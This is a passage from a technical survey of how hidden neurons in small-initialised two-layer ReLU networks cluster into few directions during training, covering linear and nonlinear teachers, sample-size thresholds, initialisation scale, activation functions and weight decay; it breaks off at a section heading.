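The noise has no effect on the expected push, so D(w) is the mean of x(x·β) with inactive samples counting as zero. The vector x(x·β) is the same for x and −x, because both factors change sign. The half-space on which the neuron is active therefore contributes exactly as much as the opposite half-space. Together they contribute Σβ, so

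D(w) = ½Σβ for every w.

The neuron's direction determines which samples activate it, but every half-space gives the same average. Tsikouras and colleagues derive the Gaussian version of this identity and note that one might have expected the push to favour neurons that already point the right way.

G(w) is then the linear function ½ w·Σβ. On the sphere, it has one maximum, in the direction of Σβ, and one minimum, in the opposite direction. Neurons with positive output weights turn toward Σβ, and those with negative ones turn toward −Σβ. If φ is the angle between a neuron and its target direction, tan(φ/2) shrinks by a factor of e every 1/|D| units of time. A neuron that starts at 90 degrees from its target comes within 6 degrees after about 3/|D| units, and one that starts at 170 degrees takes about 5.4/|D|.

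*When Both Layers Learn* (2026), by Tinaz, Xie and Soltanolkotabi, analyzes the same mechanism in discrete steps for a network of two neurons. Each step adds half the teacher's vector, multiplied by the neuron's output weight and the step size, to each neuron's incoming weights. The other terms in the update are much smaller because the starting weights are small. After a number of steps inversely proportional to the step size and the teacher's length, each neuron is within a small fixed angle of its side of the teacher's line. The probability that this fails decreases exponentially with d.

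The target is Σβ rather than β, and the two can point in quite different directions. Suppose two uncorrelated coordinates have variances 4 and 1, and β = (1, 1). Then Σβ = (4, 1), which is 31 degrees away from β. Early alignment would gather the neurons along Σβ, and they would have to turn toward the teacher's direction β later. Boursier and Flammarion avoid this by assuming that Σ is close to the identity matrix.

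The derivation also requires symmetric inputs. Appending a coordinate fixed at 1 breaks this symmetry, because −x would need a −1 in that coordinate. So the result for a linear teacher doesn't carry over directly to networks with constant terms.

With a finite sample, Boursier and Flammarion obtain exactly two extremal vectors, but only by also assuming that no input lies too close to the plane perpendicular to β. A small enough error in Dₙ then cannot move it across a border between cones, so Dₙ(w) falls in the same cone for every w. The gap around the plane has a relative width of order 1/√d, and the error is of order d√(log n / n), so keeping the error below the gap requires n of order d³ log d.

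Gaussian inputs have no such gap. Of 5,000 Gaussian inputs in five dimensions, about 390 lie within 3 degrees of the plane perpendicular to Σβ. Their borders pass close to Σβ and cut the region around it into thin cones, some of which may have their own extremal vectors. Boursier and Flammarion expect any extra vectors to be concentrated around the main two.

Without counting extremal vectors, Tsikouras and colleagues show that for Gaussian inputs the average of xxᵀ over all samples, with inactive samples counted as zero, is close to half the identity matrix for all neuron directions at once. It follows that every neuron lies within an angle of order ε log(1/ε) of the teacher's line, where ε is the desired accuracy. The number of samples required is proportional to d rather than d³, up to logarithmic factors, but the result assumes noiseless labels.

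### From two samples to four

The example with samples (1, 0) and (0, 1) and labels 1 and 2 shows the same effect on a small scale. With these two samples, neurons with positive output weights settled in three directions, and a quarter of them never moved. Adding (−1, 0) with label −1 and (0, −1) with label −2 gives four samples in two dimensions. All four labels follow the linear function p + 2q, and the dataset contains the negative of each input.

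| Signs of (w₁, w₂) | D with two samples | D with four samples |
|---|---|---|
| (+, +) | (0.5, 1) | (0.25, 0.5) |
| (+, −) | (0.5, 0) | (0.25, 0.5) |
| (−, +) | (0, 1) | (0.25, 0.5) |
| (−, −) | (0, 0) | (0.25, 0.5) |

In the quadrant (+, −), a neuron is active on (1, 0) and (0, −1), so the push is [1·(1, 0) − 2·(0, −1)]/4 = (1, 2)/4. Every other quadrant gives the same vector, so G(w) = (w₁ + 2w₂)/4 is linear. Its only critical directions are ±(1, 2)/√5. Neurons with positive output weights turn toward (1, 2)/√5, and those with negative output weights turn toward −(1, 2)/√5. There is also no longer an inactive quadrant, because every neuron off the axes is now active on exactly two samples.

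Dₙ is constant at n = 4 here because the samples are exact mirror images. Two extra samples would rarely have such a clear effect in random data, where Dₙ only approaches a constant as n grows. In the symmetric case, there are four cones and the push points 63 degrees above the first axis in all of them. If the two added samples are instead at (−1, 0.2) and (0.2, −1), with labels −0.6 and −1.8 from the same linear function, there are eight cones and the direction of the push ranges from 11 degrees below that axis to 101 degrees above it.

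Three quarters of the neurons with positive output weights still turn toward (1, 2)/√5. The rest, which start in the quadrant where both coordinates are negative, get stuck. For example, a neuron that starts in the direction (−1, −1) is active on both added samples. The push turns it away from (0.2, −1) until it is inactive there, but the remaining push away from (−1, 0.2) makes it active on (0.2, −1) again. It stays on the border between the two cones, near the direction (−0.98, −0.20), and shrinks. More samples would keep neurons from getting stuck this way by making the pushes in neighbouring cones more alike.

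### Nonlinear teachers

For nonlinear teachers, Boursier and Flammarion conjecture that few directions (population extremal vectors) remain whenever a small network generates the labels. They leave the proof to future work.

Simple cases with standard Gaussian inputs can be worked out by hand. Let the teacher be a single ReLU neuron with direction v, and let θ be the angle between v and a unit vector w. Then

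D(w) = ((π − θ) v + (sin θ) w) / 2π.

This vector is a linear combination of v and w, so it can lie on the line through w only if v does too. When w = −v, the vector is zero. So the only non-zero extremal vector points along v, which agrees with Boursier and Flammarion's remark that a one-neuron teacher leaves a single direction.

When a teacher has several neurons, their pushes add up. For example, the teacher y = max(0, p) + max(0, q) has two neurons at right angles, and the sum of their pushes lies on the line through w only when w = ±(1, 1)/√2. Except from exceptional starting points, all neurons with positive output weights turn toward (1, 1)/√2, 45 degrees from both of the teacher's neurons. After early alignment, the layer has few directions, as the conjecture predicts, but they aren't the teacher's directions, and there are too few of them to represent the teacher.

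Taken literally, however, the conjecture has exceptions. One is y = |p|, which is also a teacher with two neurons, since |p| = max(0, p) + max(0, −p). Neurons with positive output weights turn toward one of the two directions along the first axis. But for any unit vector w perpendicular to that axis, the push is w/π, which points along w. In three or more dimensions there are infinitely many such directions, and neurons with negative output weights spread out among them. Because all labels are positive, these neurons shrink as they turn and contribute little at this stage. A correct version of the conjecture would have to exclude such symmetric teachers or count only the directions in which neurons grow.

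Theoretical work in 2026 has strengthened the linear case more than the nonlinear one. Tsikouras and colleagues cover every width of two or more, but only for linear teachers, and they list richer targets among the open problems. Town and colleagues allow arbitrary non-zero labels but assume orthogonal inputs, which rules out having more samples than input dimensions.

Some earlier proofs cover richer targets but prove less about directions. Tsikouras and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues for labels that depend on a few projections of a Gaussian input. With weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights during training, the neurons approach the subspace that those projections span. If that subspace has two or more dimensions, neurons can still point in infinitely many directions within it.

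## Whether the clusters last to the end of training

Early alignment ends once the neurons are long enough that the network's output is no longer negligible. The push D on each neuron then depends on the errors yₖ − f(xₖ) instead of the labels yₖ, and this change could make the directions in a cluster spread out again. Boursier and Flammarion observe that clusters mostly survive in practice, and they prove this for a linear teacher.

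### Growing clusters tighten

Two neurons i and j that are active on the same samples have the same D. Their weights obey dw/dt = aD and da/dt = w·D, so

d(aᵢaⱼ)/dt = aⱼ(wᵢ·D) + aᵢ(wⱼ·D) = d(wᵢ·wⱼ)/dt,

and the difference aᵢaⱼ − wᵢ·wⱼ stays constant. For balanced neurons whose output weights share a sign, this difference is the product of their lengths times 1 − cos φ, where φ is the angle between them. If both neurons grow a hundredfold, 1 − cos φ shrinks by a factor of 10,000, and an angle of 10 degrees becomes 0.1 degrees. A cluster that shrinks spreads out again by the same rule.

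The rule fails when the border of some sample runs between the two neurons, because only one of them then responds to that sample. Nonlinear teachers can split a cluster in this way. Take the teacher y = max(0, p) + max(0, q) with standard Gaussian inputs in two dimensions. Early alignment gathers the neurons with positive output weights around (1, 1)/√2, halfway between the teacher's two directions. Let A be the cluster's strength, meaning that the network computes A max(0, (p + q)/√2). The formula for a one-neuron teacher gives the push from the labels and, with a minus sign, the push from the network's own output. For a neuron at a small angle δ from the centre of the cluster, the two together give

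dδ/dt ≈ (0.5A − 0.31) δ.

The neuron moves toward the centre until A exceeds 0.61, then moves away. The cluster stops growing at A = 1.51, and by then δ is growing by a factor of e every 2.2 units of time. Neurons on either side of the centre drift apart, each toward the teacher direction on its own side.

With a linear teacher β, the corresponding rate is −½(|β| − A)δ. It stays negative until A reaches the cluster's full strength |β|, so the signal never splits the cluster unless A overshoots. Tsikouras and colleagues had to allow for a slight overshoot in their proof, and showed that the damage to the alignment stays small.

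### From alignment to least squares

Boursier and Flammarion's main theorem covers all of training for a network with a linear teacher and noisy labels. The noise must have mean zero and a finite fourth moment. The inputs must have a continuous, symmetric distribution with light tails and a covariance matrix close to the identity. Every input must also satisfy |x·β| > c|x|/√d for some constant c > 0, so that none lies too close to the plane perpendicular to β. Each output weight starts at λ/√m or −λ/√m with equal probability, and each incoming weight vector starts at a random point in a ball of radius λ/(2√m).

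Under these assumptions there is a sample count of order d³ log d above which gradient flow converges to

f(x) = max(0, β₊·x) − max(0, −β₋·x).

Here β₊ is the ordinary least-squares estimate from the samples with β·x ≥ 0, and β₋ is the estimate from the rest. Both are close to β, so the two ReLU units point in nearly opposite directions and the function is nearly linear. The result holds at any width m, provided the starting scale λ is below a threshold of order 1/d. This condition is far milder than the exponentially small weights that Min and colleagues needed for classification.

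The probability of failure is of order d²/n + 2⁻ᵐ. The second term accounts for the chance that all the output weights start with the same sign, which leaves one of the two units missing. At m = 10, this happens with probability 1/512.

The proof has four phases. During early alignment, neurons with positive output weights turn toward Σβ and the others toward −Σβ, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. Because no input lies near the plane perpendicular to β, each neuron in the positive group ends up active on exactly the samples with β·x > 0, and each neuron in the negative group on exactly the others. Each sample activates only one group, so training separates into two independent problems. On its samples, the positive group computes the linear function b₊·x, where b₊ is the sum of aⱼwⱼ over the group.

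In the slow-growth phase that follows, the output is still small and the neurons of each group draw closer together. In the fast-growth phase, b₊ approaches β₊. The push on every neuron of the group is Σ₊(β₊ − b₊), where Σ₊ is the sum of xₖxₖᵀ over the group's samples, divided by n. The cluster turns as a whole from the direction of Σβ toward that of β₊. The hard part of the proof is showing that no neuron crosses a border as the cluster turns, which is why the covariance has to be close to the identity.

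In the last phase, the squared slope of the loss is at least a constant times the loss still to be removed. That remaining loss therefore decays exponentially, and the neurons move too little after that to leave their cone. When b₊ reaches β₊, the push is exactly zero because the weighted sum of the sample errors is zero, which is the defining property of a least-squares fit, even though the individual errors are not zero.

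### The optimization threshold in experiments

The experiment with 10,000 neurons and five-dimensional inputs drops the theorem's most artificial assumptions. The inputs are Gaussian, so some lie close to the plane perpendicular to β. All the weights start as small Gaussian values. The teacher has length one and the noise has variance 0.09. Boursier and Flammarion trained each network for eight million steps of size 0.01 on batches of 32 samples.

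With few samples, the network fitted every label. It stopped doing so at around n = 2,000, and from about n = 3,000 it behaved like ordinary least squares. Boursier and Flammarion call this transition the optimization threshold. The network has 60,000 weights, so a lack of capacity doesn't explain why it stopped fitting every label.

Neuron directions changed along with the loss. The share of neurons that passed the 0.9 cosine cutoff rose from 31% at n = 500, where the network interpolates, to 91% at n = 5,000. Boursier and Flammarion describe a majority of neurons as nicely aligned even at n = 500, which can be true only at a cutoff looser than 0.9. Still, 31% is about twenty times the share expected by chance, so some clustering occurs even at sample sizes well below the threshold.

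The neurons outside the clusters also affect the fit. Boursier and Flammarion explain that a few neurons are still unaligned when early alignment ends, and that these grow later to fit a few data points. At n = 8,000 the training loss settled at about 0.082, below the noise variance of 0.09. A least-squares fit with five coefficients would bring the loss less than 0.1% below 0.09, so the unclustered neurons had fitted roughly 9% of the noise variance. The trained network is therefore close to the theorem's two-unit network but has a larger effective width.

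Boursier and Flammarion repeated the experiment in more dimensions and with a teacher of five ReLU neurons.

| Teacher | d | Interpolation stops near | Close to the best fit from about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 5 | n = 2,000 | n = 3,000 |
| Linear | 10 | n = 10,000 | n = 80,000 |
| Five ReLU neurons | 5 | n = 2,000 | n = 17,000 |

When d doubled from 5 to 10, the sample size at which interpolation stops grew by a factor of about five, and the sample size at which the network matches least squares grew by a factor of about 27. The theorem's d³ log d grows by a factor of about 11. Boursier and Flammarion read the first increase as roughly cubic and attribute the steeper second one to stray neurons. Two values of d are too few to establish an exponent, but the threshold is clearly not at a fixed ratio n/d, since interpolation stops at 400 samples per dimension when d = 5 and at 1,000 when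 d = 10.

They also replaced the ReLU with GeLU, a smooth activation function common in language models. That network already failed to interpolate at n = 500, and switching to the Adam optimizer changed little. They measured losses but not neuron directions in these additional runs, so the runs extend the evidence that interpolation fails but don't show that neurons cluster with a nonlinear teacher or a smooth activation function.

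### Why the network stops interpolating

Boursier and Flammarion attribute the failure to lost directions. Fitting noise requires neurons whose borders separate one noisy sample from its neighbours. After alignment, nearly all the neurons lie in two opposite cones, and each cone contributes one linear function with d coefficients. In five dimensions, the two functions have ten coefficients in total to fit thousands of labels. Training cannot recover the lost directions because the neurons that could have provided them now point elsewhere.

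Boursier and Flammarion discuss another explanation, which Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give for networks with a single input in *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks*. Gradient descent with step size η cannot settle at a minimum where the loss has curvature h above 2/η in some direction. Each step multiplies the distance from the minimum along that direction by 1 − ηh, which is below −1, so the weights overshoot by more every time. On this account, the minima that interpolate many noisy labels are too sharply curved for gradient descent to settle there with the step sizes in use.

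Step size cannot explain the theorem's result, since gradient flow has no steps. To test whether it explains the experiments, Boursier and Flammarion continued training the network trained on 8,000 samples for four million steps, cutting the step size by 15% every 50,000 steps until it was of order 10⁻⁸. If large steps had been keeping the network away from a nearby interpolating minimum, the loss should have dropped, but it fell only from about 0.082 to slightly above 0.0815. A separate run from scratch with a step size of 0.001 also ended near least squares.

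This is good evidence against instability in that experiment, but the continuation was so short that a very slow decline in the loss would have been hard to see. Measured as the number of steps multiplied by their size, the original run lasted 80,000 units and the continuation only about 3,300.

The GeLU result is harder to explain by lost directions. Boursier and Flammarion say their argument applies only to ReLU and leaky ReLU, and that theory predicts interpolation for infinitely wide networks with smooth activation functions. Yet their GeLU network stopped interpolating at a smaller n than the ReLU one. They suggest that noise is harder to fit because GeLU is nearly linear around zero, where the weights start. They did not repeat the test with shrinking steps for GeLU, so instability remains a possible cause. They also leave the cause open for diffusion models and in-context learning,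 where other researchers have seen networks move from interpolation to generalisation as the training data grow.

Whether the failure is a defect depends on what the network fails to fit, which in the linear experiment is noise. Least squares has an excess test error of about σ²d/n, where σ² is the noise variance. At n = 5,000 this error is 0.00009. If a network interpolates noisy labels at fixed d, its excess error doesn't fall to zero as n grows. Training past the threshold therefore gives the benefit that other analyses get by stopping early, however long training lasts.

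In the three-sample problem from Boursier and Flammarion's 2024 paper, the network needed the lost directions to fit the data, so losing them was harmful. The five-neuron teacher is an intermediate case. Between about 2,000 and 17,000 samples, the network no longer interpolates, but its training and test losses are not yet both close to the noise variance. In this range, failing to interpolate doesn't mean that the network has separated signal from noise.

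### How aligned neurons divide the fit

Neurons that share a direction can divide their combined strength in any way without changing the function. Tsikouras and colleagues show that the starting weights determine which division stochastic gradient descent produces.

Let a be the size of a neuron's output weight, and let b be the component of its incoming weights w along its side of the teacher's line. While the output is negligible, da/dt = ½|β|b and db/dt = ½|β|a, so a + b grows exponentially and a − b decays. The part of w perpendicular to the teacher hardly changes, so it becomes negligible in comparison. At the end of alignment, the neuron's strength a|w| is proportional to the square of the initial value of a + b.

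All neurons on one side then grow at nearly the same relative rate, so their shares stay almost fixed while their total strength rises to |β|. For example, if two balanced neurons start with equal length, one at 60 degrees from its target and the other at 120 degrees, their starting values of a + b are in the ratio 1.5 to 0.5. Their shares of the fit are proportional to the squares of these values, so they end with 90% and 10%.

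The experiments with d = 20 and n = 2,000 matched this prediction. Tsikouras and colleagues compared predicted and final shares over 20 runs at each of three widths from 4 to 64, and the correlation between their logarithms was at least 0.948. In another run, with 1,000 neurons and d = 2, every neuron stayed within 3 degrees of its target from step 4,340 on, and the test loss fell below 10⁻⁶ at step 6,440. The neurons therefore aligned well before the network fit the teacher, and they stayed aligned afterward. The theorem covers noiseless labels and only a finite period of training, which ends when the network has learned the teacher to the chosen accuracy.

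*When Both Layers Learn* proves convergence to an exact fit for a network with m = 2, the smallest that can represent a linear teacher. The proof requires a number of samples only proportional to d, but it assumes that one output weight starts positive and the other negative. If both start with the same sign, both neurons turn toward the same side of the teacher's line. When both output weights are positive, the network can at best output max(0, β·x), which is correct on half of the inputs and zero on the other half. Neither neuron is active on that second half, so errors there don't change either neuron's weights. In the paper's experiments with random starting weights, gradient descent got stuck only when the two signs matched, which happens half the time.

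Some of these traps remain even when the output weights have opposite signs. For any c > 0, contributions of (c + 1) max(0, β·x) and −c max(0, β·x) add up to the same function, max(0, β·x), and the slope of the expected loss is zero there too. One run with output weights fixed at 1 and −1 started from large incoming weights and ended at such a point. The proof shows that gradient descent from small random weights avoids these points.

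One experiment in that paper seems to contradict Tsikouras and colleagues. In a network of four neurons, no single neuron aligned with the teacher, though the sum of each sign group did. A likely reason is that Tsikouras and colleagues require very small starting weights, while those experiments used Xavier initialisation by default. At d = 100 and m = 4, this standard scheme gives incoming weight vectors a length of about 1.4, which is longer than the teacher's vector.

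The matching sums are not evidence of hidden clustering either, because in an exact fit built from opposed pairs of neurons along several lines, the sum over each sign group equals β or −β whatever the lines are. Only the directions of individual neurons distinguish such a fit from an aligned one.

### Few directions with fewer samples than dimensions

The rule that a small n leaves many clusters and a large n leaves few fails in several settings with n at or below d. With orthogonal inputs, the number of directions available during early alignment grows exponentially with n, but Boursier and colleagues proved in 2022 that the trained network can have an effective width of only 2 if m is of order 2ⁿ or more.

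At that width, some neuron with a positive output weight almost certainly starts active on every positive sample. Of the neurons that can fit those samples, it gets the largest push, so it grows fastest. For small enough λ, it fits all the positive labels while the others are still negligible. Another neuron does the same for the negative labels. But with 64 samples split evenly between the signs, the chance that a given neuron has a positive output weight and starts active on all 32 positive samples is one in 8.6 billion, so no layer of practical width would contain one.

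Town and colleagues describe what happens at realistic widths as λ goes to zero. Each neuron turns toward its own combination of samples and grows at a rate set by that combination. The first neuron to reach a noticeable length fits all the samples it can. Those samples then stop influencing the other neurons, which turn toward the samples that remain and continue growing from the lengths they have already reached. The loss therefore stays flat for long periods and drops suddenly each time a neuron becomes large. In a run with six neurons and 64 samples, the loss dropped at the times Town and colleagues had computed without training the network.

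Each new neuron fits about half of the remaining labels of its sign, so about log₂ n neurons per sign fit nearly all of them. With 32 positive and 32 negative samples, that is about a dozen large neurons in total. A layer of 30 neurons would still have 30 different directions after early alignment, but more than half of them would stay tiny. Boursier and Flammarion conjectured that the effective width in this regime increases with n. The halving argument supports this conjecture if one ignores the tiny neurons, but the increase is only logarithmic.

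The resulting network's weight norm is also not much larger than that of the network with two neurons. If all labels have size one, a neuron that fits k samples adds √k to half the squared norm of the network's weights. Repeatedly halving the n₊ positive samples gives a total of about 2.4√n₊, compared with √n₊ for a single neuron. Town and colleagues prove an upper bound of 5√n₊ for labels of this size, with a matching term for the negative samples. The network can interpolate with a layer only a few multiples of log n wide, so mild overparameterisation is enough to fit the data well but not to reach the smallest number of directions.

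Replacing ReLU with leaky ReLU removes the need for huge width. Leaky ReLU multiplies negative inputs by a small slope γ instead of setting them to zero, so every sample always pushes every neuron. With orthogonal inputs, the push raises a neuron's response to sample k if its output weight and yₖ have the same sign, and lowers it otherwise. All neurons with positive output weights therefore become active on every positive sample and inactive on every negative one. They end early alignment in the same direction. In the earlier two-sample example, where ReLU neurons settle in three directions, leaky ReLU neurons with positive output weights all turn toward (1, 2)/√5.

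Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) proved a related result for classification in *Implicit Bias in Leaky ReLU Networks Trained on High-Dimensional Data*. If the inputs are nearly orthogonal, which for Gaussian inputs requires d to exceed roughly n², gradient flow converges in direction to a weight matrix of rank at most two. The neurons also cluster, which low rank alone would not guarantee, because those whose output weights share a sign respond to the samples in the same pattern, so gradient flow pushes them in the same direction.

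Ordinary ReLU networks also end with two directions when the classes are orthogonally separable, meaning that inner products are positive between inputs from the same class and negative or zero between inputs from different classes. Phuong and Lampert (2021) studied this case in *The Inductive Bias of ReLU Networks on Orthogonally Separable Data*. After early alignment, each surviving neuron is active on all of one class and none of the other, so each cluster acts as a linear classifier for its class. The usual classification losses never reach zero, and the weights keep growing. The samples with the smallest outputs come to dominate the gradient, and each cluster turns toward its class's maximum-margin direction, the unit vector whose smallest inner product with the inputs of that class is as large as possible. The hidden representations of each class then lie along a single ray, a weaker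 pattern than neural collapse. Orthogonal separability depends on the angles between inputs and can hold with n below d or far above it, and two directions remain in either case.

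## Initial weight size, activation function, weight decay and depth

The theorems so far mostly concern two-layer networks of ReLU or leaky ReLU neurons that start from small weights and train without a penalty on weight size. Changing any of these conditions can create or remove clusters even if n and d stay the same.

### The size of the starting weights

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Phase diagram for two-layer ReLU neural networks at infinite-width limit*, mapped how training depends on the starting weights as the hidden layer becomes infinitely wide. Let s_a be the standard deviation of the starting output weights, and s_w that of each coordinate of the incoming weight vectors. Both can shrink as the width m grows. The map has two axes, γ and γ′, defined for large m by

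s_a · s_w ≈ m^(−γ) and s_a / s_w ≈ m^(−γ′).

A larger γ means each neuron contributes less to the output at the start. A positive γ′ means the output weights start smaller than the incoming ones.

A rough calculation gives the boundary between the regimes. Fitting labels of order one requires outputs of order one. If all m neurons change their weights by about their starting size in a coordinated way, the output changes by about m · s_a · s_w = m^(1−γ). With m = 10,000 and γ = 0.5, this is 100, so a relative weight change of about 1% is enough to fit the labels, and the neurons hardly turn. With γ = 1.75, it is 0.001, so the neurons' contributions have to grow about a thousandfold.

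The incoming weights can also barely move when γ is above 1, provided the output weights start much smaller than the incoming weights. The output weights then grow to nearly s_w before the incoming weights change much, which allows outputs of order m · s_w² = m^(1−γ+γ′). If γ′ exceeds γ − 1, the network can fit the data by changing only the output weights. This condition always holds when s_w = 1, because γ and γ′ are then equal, so shrinking only the output weights never produces clusters in a very wide layer.

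| Regime | Condition | Relative change of incoming weights as m grows |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | γ < 1 or γ′ > γ − 1 | goes to 0 |
| Critical | on the boundary | stays of order one |
| Condensed | γ > 1 and γ′ < γ − 1 | grows without limit |

The linear regime includes the lazy training that Chizat and colleagues described. The common LeCun and He initialisations fall in this regime, with γ and γ′ both equal to ½. Xavier initialisation lies on the boundary, at γ = 1 and γ′ = 0.

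Luo and colleagues prove the results in the last column of the table, but they don't prove that clusters form. A large relative change doesn't imply clusters, because neurons can grow a thousandfold without changing direction. Their proof for the condensed regime also assumes that training brings the loss below 1/(32n). Small starting weights can prevent this, as in Boursier and Flammarion's three-sample problem.

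The evidence for clusters comes from experiments. Luo and colleagues trained 1,000 neurons on four points with one-dimensional inputs. At γ = 0.5 the final directions were close to the initial ones, while at γ = 1.75 the neurons with appreciable weights had clustered in a few directions. As the width rose from 1,000 to a million, the clusters became sharper in the condensed regime and stayed about equally sharp on its boundary.

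The same pattern appeared on MNIST, but that evidence is weaker. The inputs have 784 coordinates, so Luo and colleagues plotted only each neuron direction's projection onto one fixed vector. Even random directions typically project to within about 0.04 of zero in 784 dimensions, so a narrow band of projections doesn't show that the directions cluster.

The diagram shows only powers of m, not constant factors. Boursier and Flammarion initialize their weights at size λ/√m, which gives γ = 1 and γ′ = 0 for every λ. Their networks therefore lie on the boundary, yet their neurons cluster if λ is small enough. For a network of finite width, the position in the diagram is only a rough guide to whether neurons cluster.

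Width matters even if the standard deviation stays fixed. If all weights start with a standard deviation of 0.01, m · s_a · s_w is 0.01 at m = 100, so the neurons have to grow. At m = 1,000,000 it is 100, and they barely need to move. For this reason, Xu, Zhang and Zhou recommend that software libraries let users set the exponent g in a standard deviation of m^(−g). If both layers use the same exponent, the boundary is at g = ½.

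### The activation function near zero

When the initial weights are small, the activation function affects early training only through its behaviour near zero. A smooth activation function σ has multiplicity p if σ and its first p − 1 derivatives equal zero at z = 0 but its p-th derivative does not. Near zero, σ(z) is then roughly a constant times z^p. Both tanh and SiLU, a smooth function similar to ReLU (z/(1 + e^(−z))), have multiplicity 1, and z·tanh(z) has multiplicity 2. ReLU has no multiplicity because it is not differentiable at zero.

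For tanh, the first-order expansion is tanh(z) ≈ z, with a slope of about 1. Every sample then pushes every neuron, whatever its direction, and the equations for one neuron become

dw/dt = aD and da/dt = w·D, with D = (1/n) Σₖ yₖ xₖ.

The sum runs over all n samples, so D no longer depends on w. As with ReLU neurons and a linear teacher, a + b grows like e^(|D|t), where b is the component of w along D, while the part of w perpendicular to D stays constant. Neurons turn toward D if a + b starts positive and toward −D otherwise. If a + b starts at 0.001 and the perpendicular part has length 0.002, the neuron is within 1.6 degrees of D after 5/|D| units of time.

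So a tanh layer starts with one pair of opposite directions for any n and d, as long as D isn't zero. With the samples (1, 0) and (0, 1) and labels 1 and 2, ReLU neurons settle in three directions, but all tanh neurons turn toward ±(1, 2)/√5. With 64 orthogonal samples, ReLU neurons can have billions of possible directions, while tanh neurons still have two. Opposite tanh neurons can replace each other if the sign of the output weight is flipped, since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z).

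Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Phase Diagram of Initial Condensation for Two-layer Neural Networks*, made this argument rigorous for smooth activation functions of multiplicity 1. They proved that in the condensed regime, which has the same boundary as for ReLU, the share of the layer's total weight length lying along D approaches 1 as m grows. The theorem has no condition on n/d. It allows individual neurons to stay unaligned if their weight vectors are short enough, which happens when a + b starts near zero.

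GeLU also has multiplicity 1. The GeLU network that stopped interpolating in Boursier and Flammarion's experiments therefore probably began training with most of its neurons near a single line, though this is untested.

For multiplicity 2, the function that neurons climb or descend is

G(w) = (1/n) Σₖ yₖ (w·xₖ)² = w·Mw, with M = (1/n) Σₖ yₖ xₖxₖᵀ.

On the unit sphere, G is largest along the eigenvector of M with the largest eigenvalue and smallest along the one with the smallest eigenvalue. Neurons with positive output weights turn toward the first eigenvector or its opposite, and those with negative output weights turn toward the second or its opposite, which gives up to four directions.

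Xu, Zhang and Zhou report matching counts in networks of 100 neurons trained to fit sin(x), with starting weights of standard deviation 10⁻⁴. Early in training, the tanh neurons clustered along one pair of opposite directions, and the neurons with activation z·tanh(z) clustered along two such pairs. The paper also cites 2022 experiments by Zhou and colleagues, which suggest that an activation function of multiplicity p produces at most 2p initial directions.

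This limit can't hold for every dataset. One counterexample has four orthogonal samples, (1, 0, 0, 0) and so on, all with label 1, and the activation z²·tanh(z), which has multiplicity 3. To leading order, G is a quarter of the sum of the cubes of the neuron's four weights. It has a maximum at each sample's direction and a minimum at each opposite direction, so neurons can gather at eight directions rather than six. Zhou and colleagues' theory covers only p = 1 and, for larger p, inputs with one coordinate. Chen and colleagues describe the proofs as heuristic.

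These counts apply only while the weights are small. When 1,000 tanh neurons were trained to learn tanh(x), they still formed one pair of opposite directions at the end of training, because a single neuron can represent that function. But when Xu, Zhang and Zhou trained 100 ReLU neurons on a sum of four ReLU functions, the number of directions rose during training, which they describe as typical.

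They connect it to what they call the embedding principle. If a narrow network has reached a point where the gradient is zero, copying one of its neurons and dividing the output weight among the copies gives a wider network whose gradient is also zero. A wide clustered network can therefore stall where a narrow one would. But the wide network may have extra downhill directions there, which would let the copies separate and training continue.

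### Weight decay and dropout

In gradient flow, weight decay adds −ρw to dw/dt and −ρa to da/dt, where ρ is the decay coefficient. The term −ρw points opposite to w, so it shrinks a neuron's weight vector without changing its direction. Still, Xu, Lin and colleagues found that weight decay can make neurons cluster even when the initial weights are large.

Their main experiment used 200 ReLU neurons and the four inputs −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1, with a constant coordinate, so n = 4 and d = 2. The labels came from a teacher with two ReLU neurons. Xu, Lin and colleagues compared three runs of 80,000 steps:

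| Standard deviation of starting weights | ρ | Fitting | Final neuron directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0 | within a few hundred steps | no clusters |
| 0.12 | 0.001 | within a few hundred steps | two dominant groups and a weak third one |
| 0.005 | 0 | slower | two dominant groups, with some weak neurons scattered |

In the second run, the neurons in the weak third group had almost no weight on x and a positive weight on the constant coordinate, so they added a nearly constant amount to the output.

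In the run with weight decay, the training error was lowest at step 447, when the directions were still widely scattered. The neurons' contributions then shrank until about step 16,000. Most of the clustering happened after that, and the error on new inputs also fell late in training.

The effect depends on the small errors that weight decay leaves behind. Without decay, the errors go to zero and the neurons stop turning. With decay, they settle near

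y − f ≈ ρ(K + ρI)⁻¹y,

where y and f are the lists of labels and outputs, I is the identity matrix, and K is the tangent kernel, an n × n matrix that determines how quickly gradient descent corrects errors. Along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue k, a fraction ρ/(k + ρ) of the labels remains unfitted. For ρ = 0.001, this is 0.1% at k = 1 and 1% at k = 0.1. As decay shrinks the weights, K shrinks too. The remaining errors grow and turn the neurons more strongly toward extremal vectors, now computed from the errors instead of the labels.

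A short calculation explains why the last stage is slow. A balanced neuron with direction u keeps a constant length only if the push from the errors cancels the decay, which requires u·D = ρ. Under this condition, once the neuron is nearly aligned with D, the angle between them shrinks by a factor of e every 1/ρ units of time. With ρ = 0.001 and steps of size 0.1, each such reduction takes 10,000 steps, so the 64,000 steps after the contributions stabilised were enough to narrow a cluster about 600-fold.

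The proof has gaps between its stages. For wide layers, Xu, Lin and colleagues prove that the errors quickly settle near the formula above. They prove that a group of neurons contracts only if its weights are balanced, its neurons stay in one activation sector, and its attracting direction persists and moves slowly enough. The experiments support these assumptions, but nothing guarantees that training satisfies them. The clusters also need not match the teacher's neurons. With three-neuron teachers, more than three groups formed.

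Neurons that are inactive on every sample never join a cluster. Weight decay shortens their weight vectors but doesn't change their directions. With these four inputs, about a quarter of randomly initialized neurons, or about 50 of the 200, are inactive on all samples. Over 80,000 steps, decay shrinks their contributions by a factor of about nine million, but they still point in about 50 different directions. Counting directions without considering length would include all of them, although the output depends on only three groups.

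Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons at each training step, can have a similar effect. Xu, Zhang and Zhou report that it made neurons cluster in tanh networks that were 1,000 neurons wide and did not have small starting weights, and that the loss fell faster than with small starting weights. They argue intuitively, without a proof, that the remaining neurons have to replace the missing ones, which favours neurons with similar outputs.

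### More layers

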